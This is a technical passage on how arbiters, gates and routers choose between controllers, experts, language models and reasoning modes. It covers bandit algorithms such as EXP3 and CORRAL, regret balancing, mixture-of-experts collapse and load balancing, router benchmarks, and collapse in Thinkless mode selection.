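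EXP3 corrects for the missing results by *importance weighting*. If the arbiter picks a controller with probability p and the loss is ℓ, it records a loss of ℓ/p for that controller and 0 for the others. Suppose a controller has a 10% chance of being picked and always has a loss of 0.8. The arbiter records a loss of 8 about one time in ten, which averages out to the correct 0.8. But the individual records vary widely, so the arbiter needs more rounds to tell good controllers from bad ones.

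The arbiter also has to *explore*, or sometimes choose a controller that currently looks worse. Suppose the planner fails its first delivery because someone has locked a door. An arbiter that always picks the controller with the best average would never use the planner again, so it could never correct the mistake. EXP3 chooses at random and always gives every controller some chance of being picked.

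EXP4 can learn about several controllers from one result because it assigns credit to the action instead of the controller. Suppose controllers with a combined weight of 0.8 recommend turning left, and the robot turns left and loses 1. The arbiter records a loss of 1/0.8 = 1.25 for each of these controllers, including those it would not have picked.

The regret of EXP4 over T rounds, with K actions and N controllers, is at most √(2KT ln N), according to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). For 10 controllers and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 215 with ten actions and 118 with three. Hedge's bound was 34, so most of the increase comes from seeing only one result per round.

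### Controllers that are still learning

These guarantees compare the arbiter with how the controllers performed during the run. That is a poor standard if the controllers are still learning, because the arbiter's choices affect how good they become.

Suppose a robot's habit delivers 60% of parcels on time. A new planner delivers 40% on time over its first 100 deliveries, while it builds a map, and 90% after that. On its own, the planner would deliver 850 of 1,000 parcels on time. An arbiter that compares 40% with 60% soon gives the planner few deliveries. If the planner gets only 50, it never finishes its map, and the robot delivers about 590 parcels on time. The arbiter's regret looks like only about 10 parcels, because the habit alone would have delivered 600 and the planner's record was worse.

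In *starvation*, a controller stays poor because the arbiter rarely chooses it, so it rarely gets the feedback it needs to improve. Gates can starve experts in the same way when the two train together. *Rate-adaptive model selection over a collection of black-box contextual bandit algorithms* (Bibaut, Chambaz and van der Laan, 2020) explains that the losses of a starved controller and a frequently chosen one are not comparable, because the latter has learned from much more data.

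Their remedy is to compare controllers after the same number of uses. The arbiter chooses at random in a shrinking share of rounds. In the other rounds, it picks the controller with the best average over an equal number of uses, adjusted for how fast each one should learn. In the example, the planner's average overtakes the habit's once each has made about 167 deliveries. The method can recover from the planner's slow start, but only if the random rounds continue long enough.

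### The impossibility result and CORRAL

Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016) proved in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* that no arbiter can solve this problem for every possible set of controllers. Their proof uses a small example with four actions and two possible environments. In one environment, actions 1 and 2 have losses of 0.1 and 0.2, and actions 3 and 4 have losses of 0.3 and 0.4, with the order within each pair unknown. In the other environment, the two pairs swap losses.

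One controller uses only actions 1 and 2. It tries action 1 in the first round and learns from the loss which of the two is better. If it doesn't receive a valid loss in that round, it chooses between them at random from then on. The other controller does the same with actions 3 and 4. Each makes at most one mistake when it runs alone in the right environment.

An arbiter has no information about which environment it is in, so in at least one of them it has a substantial chance of starting with the wrong controller. The right controller then misses its only chance to learn. Even if the arbiter uses that controller in every later round, the average loss per round is 0.05 higher than it should be, so the regret grows in proportion to time.

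These controllers are designed to be fragile, and most real learning algorithms can recover from missing a round. Agarwal and colleagues therefore add a *stability condition*. Each controller receives importance-weighted losses. When the arbiter chooses it, it receives its loss divided by p, its probability of being chosen, and otherwise it receives 0. Let ρ be the largest value of 1/p during the run. A controller is stable if this weighting multiplies its regret by no more than about ρ^α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. For example, if p never falls below 1/16, then ρ is at most 16, and a controller with α = 1/2 can have at most about four times its usual regret. Most existing bandit algorithms meet the condition, some after small changes.

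EXP3 is stable but still isn't a good arbiter, because its probabilities shrink exponentially as losses accumulate, so ρ can become very large. Forcing it to explore more helps, but its regret then grows as T^(2/3), even when every controller's own regret grows only as √T. Over a million rounds, that means a regret of roughly 10,000 instead of 1,000.

Agarwal and colleagues' own arbiter, CORRAL, reduces the weights much more gently. A controller's probability of selection is

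pᵢ = 1/(ηLᵢ + Z)

where Lᵢ is its estimated total loss and Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are two controllers, and the difference in ηL between them is 10. Exponential weights would choose the worse one about once in 22,000 rounds. CORRAL's formula gives it a 9% chance.

CORRAL also raises the learning rate of controllers that it rarely chooses, so that their weights can recover faster if they later start to do well. Each controller has its own learning rate η and a threshold for 1/p. When 1/p passes the threshold, the arbiter multiplies that controller's η by exp(1/ln T), an increase of about 16% when T is 1,000 rounds, and sets the new threshold to twice the current 1/p. The learning rate never rises to more than about five times its starting value.

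The higher learning rate also has a precise role in the proof. It adds a negative term to the regret bound that grows with ρ, and this offsets the harm that a low probability of selection does to the controller. With M controllers, and leaving out constants and logarithms, CORRAL's regret is at most

√(MT) + M × R(T)

where R(T) is the regret that the controller would have had on its own. This is the right kind of comparison for the planner with the slow start. But extra controllers are now expensive, because the bound grows in proportion to M instead of its logarithm. To get the bound, the designer also has to set η using R(T), which is usually unknown.

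This need for prior knowledge is hard to avoid. *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues, 2020) proved that the arbiter's regret can grow faster than the best controller's if the arbiter is given neither the growth rate of that controller's regret nor the highest achievable reward. The paper also showed that the arbiter's regret can grow almost as fast as √T even when one controller is perfect from the start and has no regret. In its example, a second controller improves so quickly that the difference between the two shrinks slightly faster than 1/√t, so the arbiter always has a real chance of choosing the wrong one, however long it runs.

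### Regret balancing

Another approach sets in advance how much regret each controller may have. In *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL*, Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020) give every controller a *candidate regret bound*, which is the most regret it should have after n uses. In each round, the arbiter picks the controller whose bound is currently lowest. Suppose the bounds are √n for the habit and 2√n for the planner. To keep the two equal, the arbiter uses the habit four times as often. After 500 deliveries, the habit has made 400 and the planner 100, and both bounds are 20. Poor early results can't stop the planner from being used, because its share depends only on its bound.

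Some of the bounds may be wrong, so the arbiter also tests them. Suppose the habit has succeeded in 40% of its 400 deliveries. Its bound allows 20 points of regret in total, which is 5 percentage points per delivery, and sampling error might account for another 12 percentage points. If the bound is right, no policy can succeed more than 57% of the time. But the planner has succeeded in 85% of its deliveries, and even after subtracting 23 percentage points for sampling error, a success rate of at least 62% must be possible. The habit's bound is therefore wrong, and the arbiter stops using the habit.

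The guarantee requires at least one controller whose bound is correct. If all the bounds are correct, the total regret is at most about M times the best bound. If some are wrong, the regret can be larger, but it still grows as √T when the best correct bound does. The method can avoid the √T limit if the controllers with wrong bounds exceed those bounds by a wide margin, because the arbiter then eliminates these controllers early.

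Designers rarely know good bounds in advance, and theoretical ones tend to be far too loose. In *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees*, Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile (2024) let the arbiter estimate them. Their algorithm D³RB starts with a small coefficient d for each controller and uses d√n as that controller's bound. When a controller fails the test, the arbiter doubles its d instead of eliminating it, so the arbiter chooses it less often but can still return to it. A related algorithm, ED²RB, estimates d directly from the differences between average rewards.

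Such an arbiter can do better on average than any of its controllers, because it responds to how each one is doing in the current run. Some learning algorithms either find a good solution quickly or get stuck, depending on luck. If each of two independent copies gets stuck half the time, both get stuck a quarter of the time, and the arbiter can give later rounds to the copy that is working.

### Use in reinforcement learning

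Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) introduced Agent57, an early large-scale use of such rules, as the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a set of Atari video games. Its controllers were 32 policies that differed in how strongly they sought out new situations and how much they valued later rewards. At the start of each game, the arbiter chose one policy for the whole game.

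Agent57's arbiters used a version of UCB (upper confidence bound), a bandit algorithm that adds a bonus to each option's average reward, larger for options it has tried less often, and picks the option with the highest total. Standard UCB averages over all past results, which is misleading when the policies keep improving, so Agent57 counted only the most recent games, 160 for the arbiters that collected training data. Those arbiters also chose a policy at random half the time, so every policy kept gaining experience. All the policies shared one pair of neural networks, so a rarely chosen policy could still benefit from what the others learned.

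To measure the arbiter's contribution, the researchers added an arbiter to R2D2, an older agent. The number of games above the human benchmark rose from 52 to 54. On ten especially difficult games, the average score, capped at the human level, rose by nearly 20 percentage points. The gain was smaller for an agent that already had most of Agent57's other improvements. The arbiter's choices also varied to suit the game. In *Skiing*, where the reward comes only at the end, it soon settled on policies that valued later rewards highly. In *Gravitar* and several other games, it began with exploratory policies and then switched to ones that focused on scoring.

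The exact bandit algorithm may not matter much in such a system. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor that used one central arbiter for 16 policies and gradually discounted old results instead of dropping them after a fixed number of games. Its developers found that the arbiter's settings did not seem very important.

The choice of rule mattered more in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2025), where the controllers were separate agents and each learned only when the arbiter chose it. In one experiment, five agents learned three simulated movement tasks. Each agent had a different step size, which set how much it changed after each update. The researchers compared six arbiters: D³RB, ED²RB, CORRAL, the earlier form of regret balancing, EXP3 and UCB. D³RB and ED²RB performed best. UCB led early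 in training but then levelled off because it kept choosing a step size that had worked well at first, even after others became better.

In another experiment, D³RB chose between three network designs on four Atari games and performed about as well as the best design trained alone. It gave that design the largest share of the training in every game, from 41% in *Ms. Pac-Man* to 58% in *Pong*, compared with 33% if the shares had been equal. But in *Ms. Pac-Man* another design got 40%, so the arbiter barely distinguished between the two. Each curve in the study averages only three runs, and reinforcement learning results vary a lot from run to run. The method's guarantee also weakens with many agents, because the regret bound grows in proportion to their number.

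Afshar and Pacchiano also calculated how many copies of an unreliable agent an arbiter needs. If each copy fails 30% of the time, independently of the others, four copies are enough to keep the chance that all fail below 1%.

### When low regret isn't enough

All these guarantees compare the arbiter with its best controller, which may itself be bad. If the best of ten controllers fails in 600 of 1,000 deliveries, Hedge's guarantee allows 634 failures. A regret bound also limits the total loss but not when the losses occur, so the 34 extra failures could all happen at the top of the stairs. The basic bounds compare the arbiter with one fixed controller, so they guarantee little about how well it adapts when a different controller becomes the best.

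The comparison is also less meaningful when the arbiter's choices change the environment. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* gives the example of a system that predicts congestion on a network link. If operators use the predictions to reroute traffic, the predictions stop being correct. Similarly, a robot that always takes the left corridor may cause a queue there. The arbiter's regret is calculated with that queue in place, although the queue might not have formed if the robot had followed another controller all along.

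A designer can make the guarantee more useful by including a controller with acceptable results in every environment. Agarwal and colleagues show how to do this with CORRAL, combining an algorithm that learns quickly when losses follow a fixed random pattern with one that still works when an adversary chooses them. The combination's regret grows as √T with random losses and as T^(3/4) with adversarial ones. The robust algorithm's regret alone would grow as T^(2/3) with adversarial losses, so the combination gives up some protection against an adversary to learn faster when losses are random.

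## Gates trained together with the experts they choose between

Each arbiter in the previous section keeps an explicit record of its controllers' performance, and a designer chooses the rule that turns that record into weights. A gate's weights come directly from a network trained together with the experts, without such a record. The designer no longer has to define reliability, but an expert's early success affects how much it learns later.

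### The gating gradient

Suppose two experts forecast whether the lift will be busy. Expert i gives a probability pᵢ to what then happens, and the gate gives that expert a weight gᵢ. The mixture as a whole gave the outcome a probability of Σⱼ gⱼpⱼ, and training lowers the loss

L = −ln Σⱼ gⱼpⱼ

The refined formula that Jacobs and colleagues used to distinguish vowels has this form. The gate computes a score sᵢ for each expert and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. Raising sᵢ slightly changes the expert's own weight at the rate gᵢ(1 − gᵢ) and every other weight gⱼ at the rate −gᵢgⱼ. Putting these rates into the derivative of the loss gives

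∂L/∂sᵢ = −(gᵢpᵢ − gᵢ Σⱼ gⱼpⱼ) / Σⱼ gⱼpⱼ = gᵢ − hᵢ

where

hᵢ = gᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ gⱼpⱼ

The quantity hᵢ is expert i's share of the credit for the outcome. Training moves each score against the gradient, so an expert's score rises whenever its share of the credit exceeds its weight.

Suppose both weights are 0.5, and the experts gave probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the outcome that occurred. The products are 0.30 and 0.15, so the shares of credit are 0.67 and 0.33, and the gradients are −0.17 and +0.17. If the scores start at zero and the step size is 1, the weights become 0.58 and 0.42. Hedge with η = 1 and a loss of −ln p would have moved them to 0.67 and 0.33. The gate's weights move less in the same direction, but the update also changes its weights in similar contexts.

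### How small leads grow

The experts learn from the same loss. If θᵢ stands for the parameters of expert i, then

∂L/∂θᵢ = −hᵢ × ∂(ln pᵢ)/∂θᵢ

This is the gradient the expert would have if trained alone, multiplied by its share of the credit. In the example, the first expert receives two thirds of its full gradient for the case and the second receives one third. The better expert therefore gets more weight and a stronger learning signal, and each increases the other.

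The table shows the two experts over five training steps on the same case. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert has a single adjustable number, which a logistic function turns into its probability.

| Steps | Weight of first expert | Probability from first expert | Probability from second expert | First expert's share of the learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
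| 1 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.86 |

The second expert also improves, but more slowly, and its share of the learning signal keeps shrinking. The loop stops if both experts learn the case almost perfectly, because equal probabilities make hᵢ equal to gᵢ and the gradient on the gate zero. The gate also learns nothing when the experts are identical, for the same reason. One expert's early lead usually comes from the networks' random initial weights.

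An expert with a low weight recovers slowly even if it is better than its rival. Suppose it has a weight of 0.01 and gives the right outcome a probability of 0.9, while its rival gives 0.3. Its share of the credit is only 0.03, so it learns from the case at 3% of full strength. The push on its score is about a ninth of that in the first example, although its advantage is larger. CORRAL counters this starvation by raising the learning rates of rarely chosen controllers.

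The loop is useful when each expert is better in a different context. If one is slightly better in corridors and the other at lifts, each lead grows in its own context and the experts specialise. But if one expert happens to be better everywhere, the same gradient makes the gate choose it almost always, which is called collapse.

### A track record stored in parameters

The gating gradient also explains in what sense a gate has a track record. Suppose the gate is linear, as it is in most language models, so that it computes an expert's score by multiplying each feature of the context x by a parameter and adding up the results. If the parameters start at zero and the step size is α, then after many training cases the score in a new context x is

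sᵢ(x) = α Σₜ (hᵢ,ₜ − gᵢ,ₜ)(xₜ · x)

The first bracket is the amount by which the expert's credit on case t exceeded its weight, and the second measures how similar that case is to the present one. The score is therefore a sum of past successes and failures, with those from similar contexts counting most. The formula describes the basic mechanism, but it is exact only for this simple form of training, because practical methods rescale the steps and the experts' inputs keep changing.

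Unlike the averages in earlier sections, this record stores credit relative to the expert's weight at the time, so nobody can read off how often an expert succeeded or how many cases the score rests on. It also stops changing when training ends. If someone rearranges the building and the habit fails ten times in a row, an arbiter with running averages lowers the habit's weight after each failure, but a trained gate gives it the same weight on the eleventh trip unless the gate's input includes the recent failures. The weights that the gate assigns still vary from place to place, so it can appear to be learning from results when it isn't.

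### The same loop in hierarchical reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning encountered this loop when they trained a top level and its sub-policies together. In the options framework, a policy over options acts as the gate. It picks an option, and in the simplest designs only that option learns from what happens next. Many early systems used hand-designed options. Option-critic, which Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup introduced in 2017, learned the policy over options, the options and the rule for stopping each one, all from reward.

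Its options often degenerated. Sometimes one option took over the whole task, and sometimes the options became so short that the top level chose again at almost every step.

The second problem comes from the stopping rule. Training makes an option more likely to stop wherever continuing is worth less than the top level's alternatives. If the top level always picks the most valuable option, no option can be worth more than the one it picks, so accurate values can shorten an option but never lengthen it. Suppose continuing is worth 0.70 and the best alternative is worth 0.71. The option becomes more likely to stop, even if the difference is only an estimation error. In 2018, Harb, Bacon and colleagues added a "deliberation cost", a small penalty for switching. With a penalty of 0.05, this option would continue.

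*Meta-Learning Shared Hierarchies*, also from 2017, trains one set of sub-policies on many related tasks. Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, explain that the right sub-policy for a situation changes with the task, so the system has to reset its top level, the gate, at fixed intervals. After each reset, the gate learns alone for a while before the sub-policies resume training. The reset erases what the gate has learned but keeps the sub-policies' skills, so the gate has to learn again how much weight to give a sub-policy that dominated the previous task. The drawbacks are the time spent relearning and the need to decide in advance when to reset.

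Havens and colleagues proposed a top level that avoids the reset. Their agent has one sub-policy for normal periods and another for when an attacker corrupts its observations. The top level receives only each sub-policy's *advantage*, which compares the reward that followed with the reward the agent expected. This is a track record in the earlier sense, and a sudden drop in it means much the same thing in every task. However, the agent can't detect an attack until it has received an unexpected reward, so the method reacts with a delay.

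More recent systems put the experts and the gate inside one large network. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Meets In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a network that learns new control tasks from a record of earlier attempts. They wanted separate experts because training signals from conflicting tasks, such as navigating to goals in opposite directions, can cancel out in a shared network. They note that a gate tends to favour the same few experts, which then train faster and get chosen even more, so they penalise both uneven weights and uneven numbers of training examples across experts.

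### Collapse and load balancing

The largest gates of this kind are in language models. *FLAME-MoE* (Kang, Yu and Xiong, 2025) lists Gemini 1.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 among models that use mixtures of experts. Many layers in such a model have their own gate and experts. For each *token*, a word or piece of a word, the gate scores all the experts in its layer and selects the k experts with the highest scores. Only these experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by the gate. The model can therefore have many more parameters without a matching increase in computation.

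No expert in these models predicts the next word alone, so there is no pᵢ to compare. But the gradient has a similar structure. If oᵢ is an expert's output, y is the layer's combined output and the chosen experts' weights add up to 1, then

∂L/∂sᵢ = gᵢ × (∂L/∂y) · (oᵢ − y)

Training raises an expert's score if moving the layer's output slightly toward that expert's output would lower the model's loss. Experts outside the top k are not run on the token and are not trained on it, so an expert that the gate never selects gets no training at all.

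When OLMoE, an open language model from 2024, was trained without load balancing in a test run, the gate in the first layer initially sent every token to the same expert. It later began to use a second one, but the others received almost no tokens while still taking up memory. The model also predicted text less well than an otherwise identical one with load balancing.

*Load balancing* adds a penalty for uneven use to the training loss. Kang and colleagues use a common version:

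L_balance = N Σᵢ mᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, mᵢ is the share of tokens in a batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average weight that the gate gives it. With four experts and one chosen per token, even use gives a penalty of 1. If one expert gets 70% of the tokens and of the weight, and the others get 10% each, the penalty is 2.08. If one expert gets all the tokens and all the weight, it is 4. Training multiplies the penalty by a small number, typically 0.01. The penalty's gradient lowers an expert's average weight more strongly the more tokens that expert receives.

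The penalty applies to the whole batch, so a gate can satisfy it while assigning every token with certainty, provided that different tokens go to different experts. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a clean and perfectly even division of a batch is always possible. But an even division may not be the best. Suppose the habit does best on the 60% of the delivery robot's trips that are in a familiar building, and the planner does best on the other 40%. A perfectly balanced gate would have to send a sixth of the familiar trips to the planner.

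Developers can reduce this drawback by relaxing the penalty once the experts are established. When OLMoE's developers later trained the model to follow instructions and match people's preferences, it scored 57.7 on average without the penalty and 57.1 with it. Removing the penalty at that stage did not cause a collapse, and the distribution of tokens among experts hardly changed.

### How early routing settles

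Router saturation measures how soon a gate's choices become final. For each token in a test set, researchers compare the experts that the gate selects partway through training with those it selects at the end. If five of eight experts match, the token scores 62.5%, and saturation is the average over all tokens. Because saturation always reaches 100% at the end of training, researchers look at how early it rises.

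OLMoE's gates choose 8 of 64 experts, so random choices would match 12.5% of the time. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Ban&Pick* that, in the layers that settled fastest, about 60% of the gates' choices matched those of the fully trained model after 1% of pretraining, and about 80% did after 40%. The first layer took much longer to settle.

Other models show a similar pattern. In the largest model that Kang and colleagues trained, saturation rose sharply in the first few thousand of 11,029 steps, and most layers had passed 70% by the midpoint. In *On DeepSeekMoE*, Nguyen, Doan and colleagues (2026) measured saturation of up to about 60% in two smaller models after 5% of training. Later layers generally settled sooner in all three studies, perhaps because their inputs already contain more information about what the model will predict.

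In September 2026, Jha, Li and colleagues reported in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that routing also settles early when a model sees the same text repeatedly. They compared each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, with the one before it and counted how often a token's highest-scoring expert stayed the same. Agreement rose from chance to 60% in the first 10% of training and passed 95% by the end. More repetition generally raised agreement slightly, although routing seemed to become less stable again at 32 repetitions.

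| Model | Point in training | Tokens seen by then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 1% | about 20 billion | up to 60% of choices final |
| Kang and colleagues, largest model | 50% | about 11.6 billion | over 70% final in most layers |
| Nguyen and colleagues, larger model | 5% | about 1.3 billion | up to 60% final |
| Jha and colleagues, smallest models | 10% | about 0.16 billion | 60% agreement with the previous checkpoint |

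The percentages make the models look more alike than they are. One percent of OLMoE's training was almost as much text as the largest model of Kang and colleagues was trained on in total. "Early" means early relative to the length of training, and a gate that settles after 20 billion tokens has still trained on a lot of text. The last row also uses a different measure. If 5% of tokens changed experts between each pair of consecutive checkpoints, and different tokens changed each time, half of them would have changed after ten intervals.

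### From a weak lead to a decisive gate

Hu and colleagues prove two results that help explain why gates settle. They analyse a single layer that averages the experts' losses, as in the second formula of Jacobs and colleagues. The gradient on an expert's score is gᵢ(ℓᵢ − L), where ℓᵢ is the expert's loss and L is the weighted average. In the lift example, this gives −0.17 for the better expert, almost the same as before. The best expert's loss is below the average unless it already has all the weight, so each update raises its score.

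The first theorem turns this into a statement about how decisive the gate is. Suppose the best expert beats every other by at least γ on all but a fraction ε of tokens, and the mixture's loss exceeds the best expert's loss by an average of A. Then the gate gives the best expert a weight of at least 1 − δ on at least this share of tokens:

1 − ε − A/(γδ)

For example, if γ = 0.5, ε = 0.05, A = 0.01 and δ = 0.2, the gate gives the best expert at least 80% of the weight on at least 85% of tokens. The lead γ can be small, but then A must be even smaller. The theorem does not prove that training makes A small, but Hu and colleagues argue that it usually does, because the gate and the experts both reduce A.

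The second theorem covers the other half of the loop. It applies to an expert that gets all but a small fraction η of its training data from the region where it is best. If the expert's average loss falls by Δ and no single loss can exceed B, then its loss within that region falls by at least Δ − ηB. With Δ = 0.5, η = 0.05 and B = 4, the guaranteed improvement is 0.3. If Δ is only 0.1, the theorem guarantees no improvement there, because the whole drop in average loss could have come from the 5% of data from elsewhere.

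Together the theorems describe a loop in which a small lead for one expert makes the gate favour it more strongly, which increases the lead. They apply to whichever expert is currently best, and don't show that it would still be best if the others had received as much training. They are therefore compatible with useful specialisation, but also with a gate that settles on an expert only because of the gate's chance starting values.

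### Is early settling harmful?

Chen and colleagues argue that a gate trained together with its experts underuses the best ones. On their account, the gate settles while the experts are still immature and the balance penalty limits how often it can use any of them. The experts keep improving for the rest of training, but the gate goes on choosing them about as often as before.

They tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model whose gates choose 8 of 128 experts. They removed frequently used experts one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed on 1,000 mathematics questions. Most removals had little effect, but a few had a large one. Forcing the model to use one of these key experts on 24 problems it had got wrong led it to solve 5 of them.

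The intervention worked best when it was mild. Always replacing the lowest-weighted choice with a key expert lowered accuracy on two of three mathematics tests. Doing so only when the key expert was already among the gate's top 16 worked better, which suggests that the gate's ranking was roughly right. The full method, which also skips experts that contribute little, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 80.67% to 84.66%, or about one more problem out of 30. It also answered about five more of 198 graduate-level science questions correctly.

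These gains show that the final routing is not the best possible for mathematics and science tests, but early settling may not be the cause. A gate learns to predict all kinds of text, so another choice of experts may well do better on a competition even if the gate settled late. The balance penalty could also produce the same underuse in a gate that kept learning to the end.

Jha and colleagues tested one possible harm more directly and found that repeated data hurts mixtures of experts more than ordinary networks. At a fixed amount of computation, their smallest ordinary networks could be trained on the same text about 8 times with little damage, while comparable mixtures got worse from 4 repetitions onward and fell behind the ordinary networks at 32. Early routing may explain this. If a gate always sends the same tokens to the same experts, an expert that handles one sixteenth of the text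 is trained on that small portion repeatedly and can memorise it.

However, the effects of the remedies suggest that the problem lies mostly in what the experts learn, as Jha and colleagues conclude. Adding random noise to the gate's input made no clear difference to performance. Randomly switching off parts of the experts' output, a method called *dropout*, greatly reduced the damage. Jha and colleagues are inconsistent about whether dropout also changed the routing, which weakens their conclusion, but the failure of the noise is still evidence against blaming the gate alone.

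Some evidence also links faster settling to better results. Nguyen and colleagues compared the usual softmax with a gate that passes each score through a separate S-shaped function, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With scores of 4 and 0, a softmax gives weights of 98% and 2%, while this gate gives 66% and 34%. Its choices settled faster, yet it used the experts more evenly, which shows that a gate can settle early without collapsing. Results improved slightly in the larger model without shared experts, where *perplexity*, a measure of prediction error, fell from 9.51 to 9.46 and average accuracy on nine tests rose from 49.39% to 49.85%.

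Hu and colleagues deliberately strengthened the loop by adding one penalty for experts that respond alike to the same token and another that encourages tokens to follow consistent paths from layer to layer. Perplexity fell from 12.50 to 12.27 in their medium-sized standard model. A rival method that directly encourages a wider spread in the gate's scores, along with differences between the experts, raised it to 12.71. Decisive routing therefore seems to help when the experts differ, but pushing the scores apart does not reliably produce useful differences.

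Early settling looks mostly efficient when the training data are varied, perhaps partly because much of the division between experts is simple. Chen and colleagues found one expert that mostly handled digits, operators and mathematical terms, and another that handled programming code. A gate can learn to recognise such tokens early, and the distinction stays useful as the experts improve. Early settling is riskier when the right choice depends on skills that develop slowly, as with the planner that needs 100 deliveries to build its map. A better test would reset the gate late in training, as Meta-Learning Shared Hierarchies does between tasks, and let it choose again among mature experts.

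## Choosing between whole language models and between modes of reasoning

The gates in the previous section chose between experts that were still learning. A *router* sends each query to one of several language models that have already finished training, so its choices don't affect how good they become. The same is usually true of an *orchestrator*, which splits a task into subtasks and assigns them to models. Another kind of arbiter works inside a single model and decides whether to answer at once or write out a long chain of reasoning first. These two modes share parameters and often keep learning while the model learns to choose between them, so collapse is again a risk.

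### How routers choose

To train a router, developers run every model on thousands of queries and record which answers are correct. The router therefore has a result for every controller on every training query, which Hedge requires and a robot in a corridor never gets. From these records it learns to estimate the probability p that each model will answer a new query correctly. It can pick the model with the highest p or also take cost into account. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, use the score

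(1 − λ)p − λc

where c is the model's cost and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a large model has p = 0.9 and c = 1, and a small one has p = 0.7 and c = 0.05. With λ = 0.1, the large model wins by 0.71 to 0.63. With λ = 0.2, the small one wins by 0.55 to 0.52.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routers using 33 models and 21 datasets. The paper reports over 400,000 instances, each one model's answer to one prompt, although its own count is 391,645. When the routers chose between 20 small models of similar size, the leading ones performed almost equally well. One of these trains no neural network; it sorts queries into clusters and uses whichever model did best in each cluster. All the leading routers came close to the performance of a rule that assigns each dataset to its best model. Much of what they learn may therefore be how to distinguish broad types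 of task, such as mathematics and code.

In the other part, the routers chose between 13 leading models of very different prices. The best router was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or matched it at 31.7% lower cost. Several others did worse than always using GPT-5. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate, but it chose from a different set of models, so the gap doesn't measure only how well it chose.

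### Why most routers perform alike

Lu and colleagues tested 21 routers on five benchmarks, and the top five methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. One of the simplest, *k-nearest neighbours*, came second overall. It finds the training queries most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. The best configurations were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, which would always choose a model that answers correctly if there is one.

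Suppose model A answers 70% of mathematics questions correctly and model B answers 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Any router that recognises mathematics but can't tell one mathematics question from another will always pick A and get 70%. A perfect router fails only when both models do, on 12% of questions, so it gets 88%. Getting closer to 88% requires predicting which questions A will get wrong.

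The routers' choices fit this explanation. They picked the strongest models about as often on hard queries, which only a few models could answer, as on all queries. Hard queries made up between 8.5% and 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and the perfect router. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that two of the leading routers were right less than a quarter of the time on queries that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly.

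Routers with similar accuracy can make very different choices. On one benchmark, Lu and colleagues found pairs of good routers that disagreed on up to 70% of queries. But each router gained about as many correct answers from these disagreements as it lost, so the typical difference in accuracy was about half a percentage point or less.

The perfect router is also a somewhat unfair standard because it counts lucky guesses as correct. If nine models guess at random on a question with four options, at least one of them is right 92% of the time. To test the effect of luck, Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers from each model and scored the majority answer. About 93% of the gap remained, so luck that varies between attempts explains little of it. This test would still count a model as correct if it made the same lucky guess every time.

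The researchers increased the training set from about 23,000 queries to 302,000, used a larger network to process the queries, and trained that network together with the router. Across eight routers, these changes raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average, leaving it 13.27 points below the perfect router. Nearest neighbours, given the same data and larger network but no joint training, matched the eight routers' average. This suggests that the query alone may not contain enough information to predict where a particular model will make mistakes. Lu and colleagues propose also giving the router the beginning of a model's attempt. Their benchmarks test routers on queries similar to those in training, which is easier than handling unfamiliar ones.

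### Letting a model choose its own mode

A model that chooses its own mode may have better information for the choice, because the same network also produces the answer. In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do this. It begins every response with a *control token* that selects either a short answer or long reasoning. The two modes are the controllers, and the weight of each is the probability of its control token.

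The model first learned to imitate long answers from a reasoning model and short answers from an ordinary one. The training data included both kinds of answer for every question, so neither mode had an advantage at the start. Reinforcement learning then taught the model when to use each. A correct short answer received a reward of 1, a correct long one slightly less, and a wrong answer −1.

The standard method for this stage is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). It samples several answers to the same question, eight in this case, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The usual version averages the training signal over all the tokens in an answer. If the answer has T tokens after the control token, the control token's share of the signal is

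1/(T + 1)

The control token's share of the signal is 1/101 for a 100-token answer and 1/5,001 for a 5,000-token answer, which is about a fiftieth as large.

### How the imbalance causes collapse

Let p be the probability of long mode, and let D be the total by which the long answers to a question exceed the group's average reward. The short answers then fall below the average by the same total. If all the long answers have T_L tokens and all the short ones have T_S, the push toward long mode is proportional to

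D × [(1 − p)/(T_L + 1) + p/(T_S + 1)]

The bracket is always positive, so the push has the right direction, but its size is distorted. With lengths of 5,000 and 100, the bracket is 0.0089 when p = 0.9 and 0.0012 when p = 0.1. For the same difference in reward, the model therefore moves away from long mode nearly eight times as easily as it moves back.

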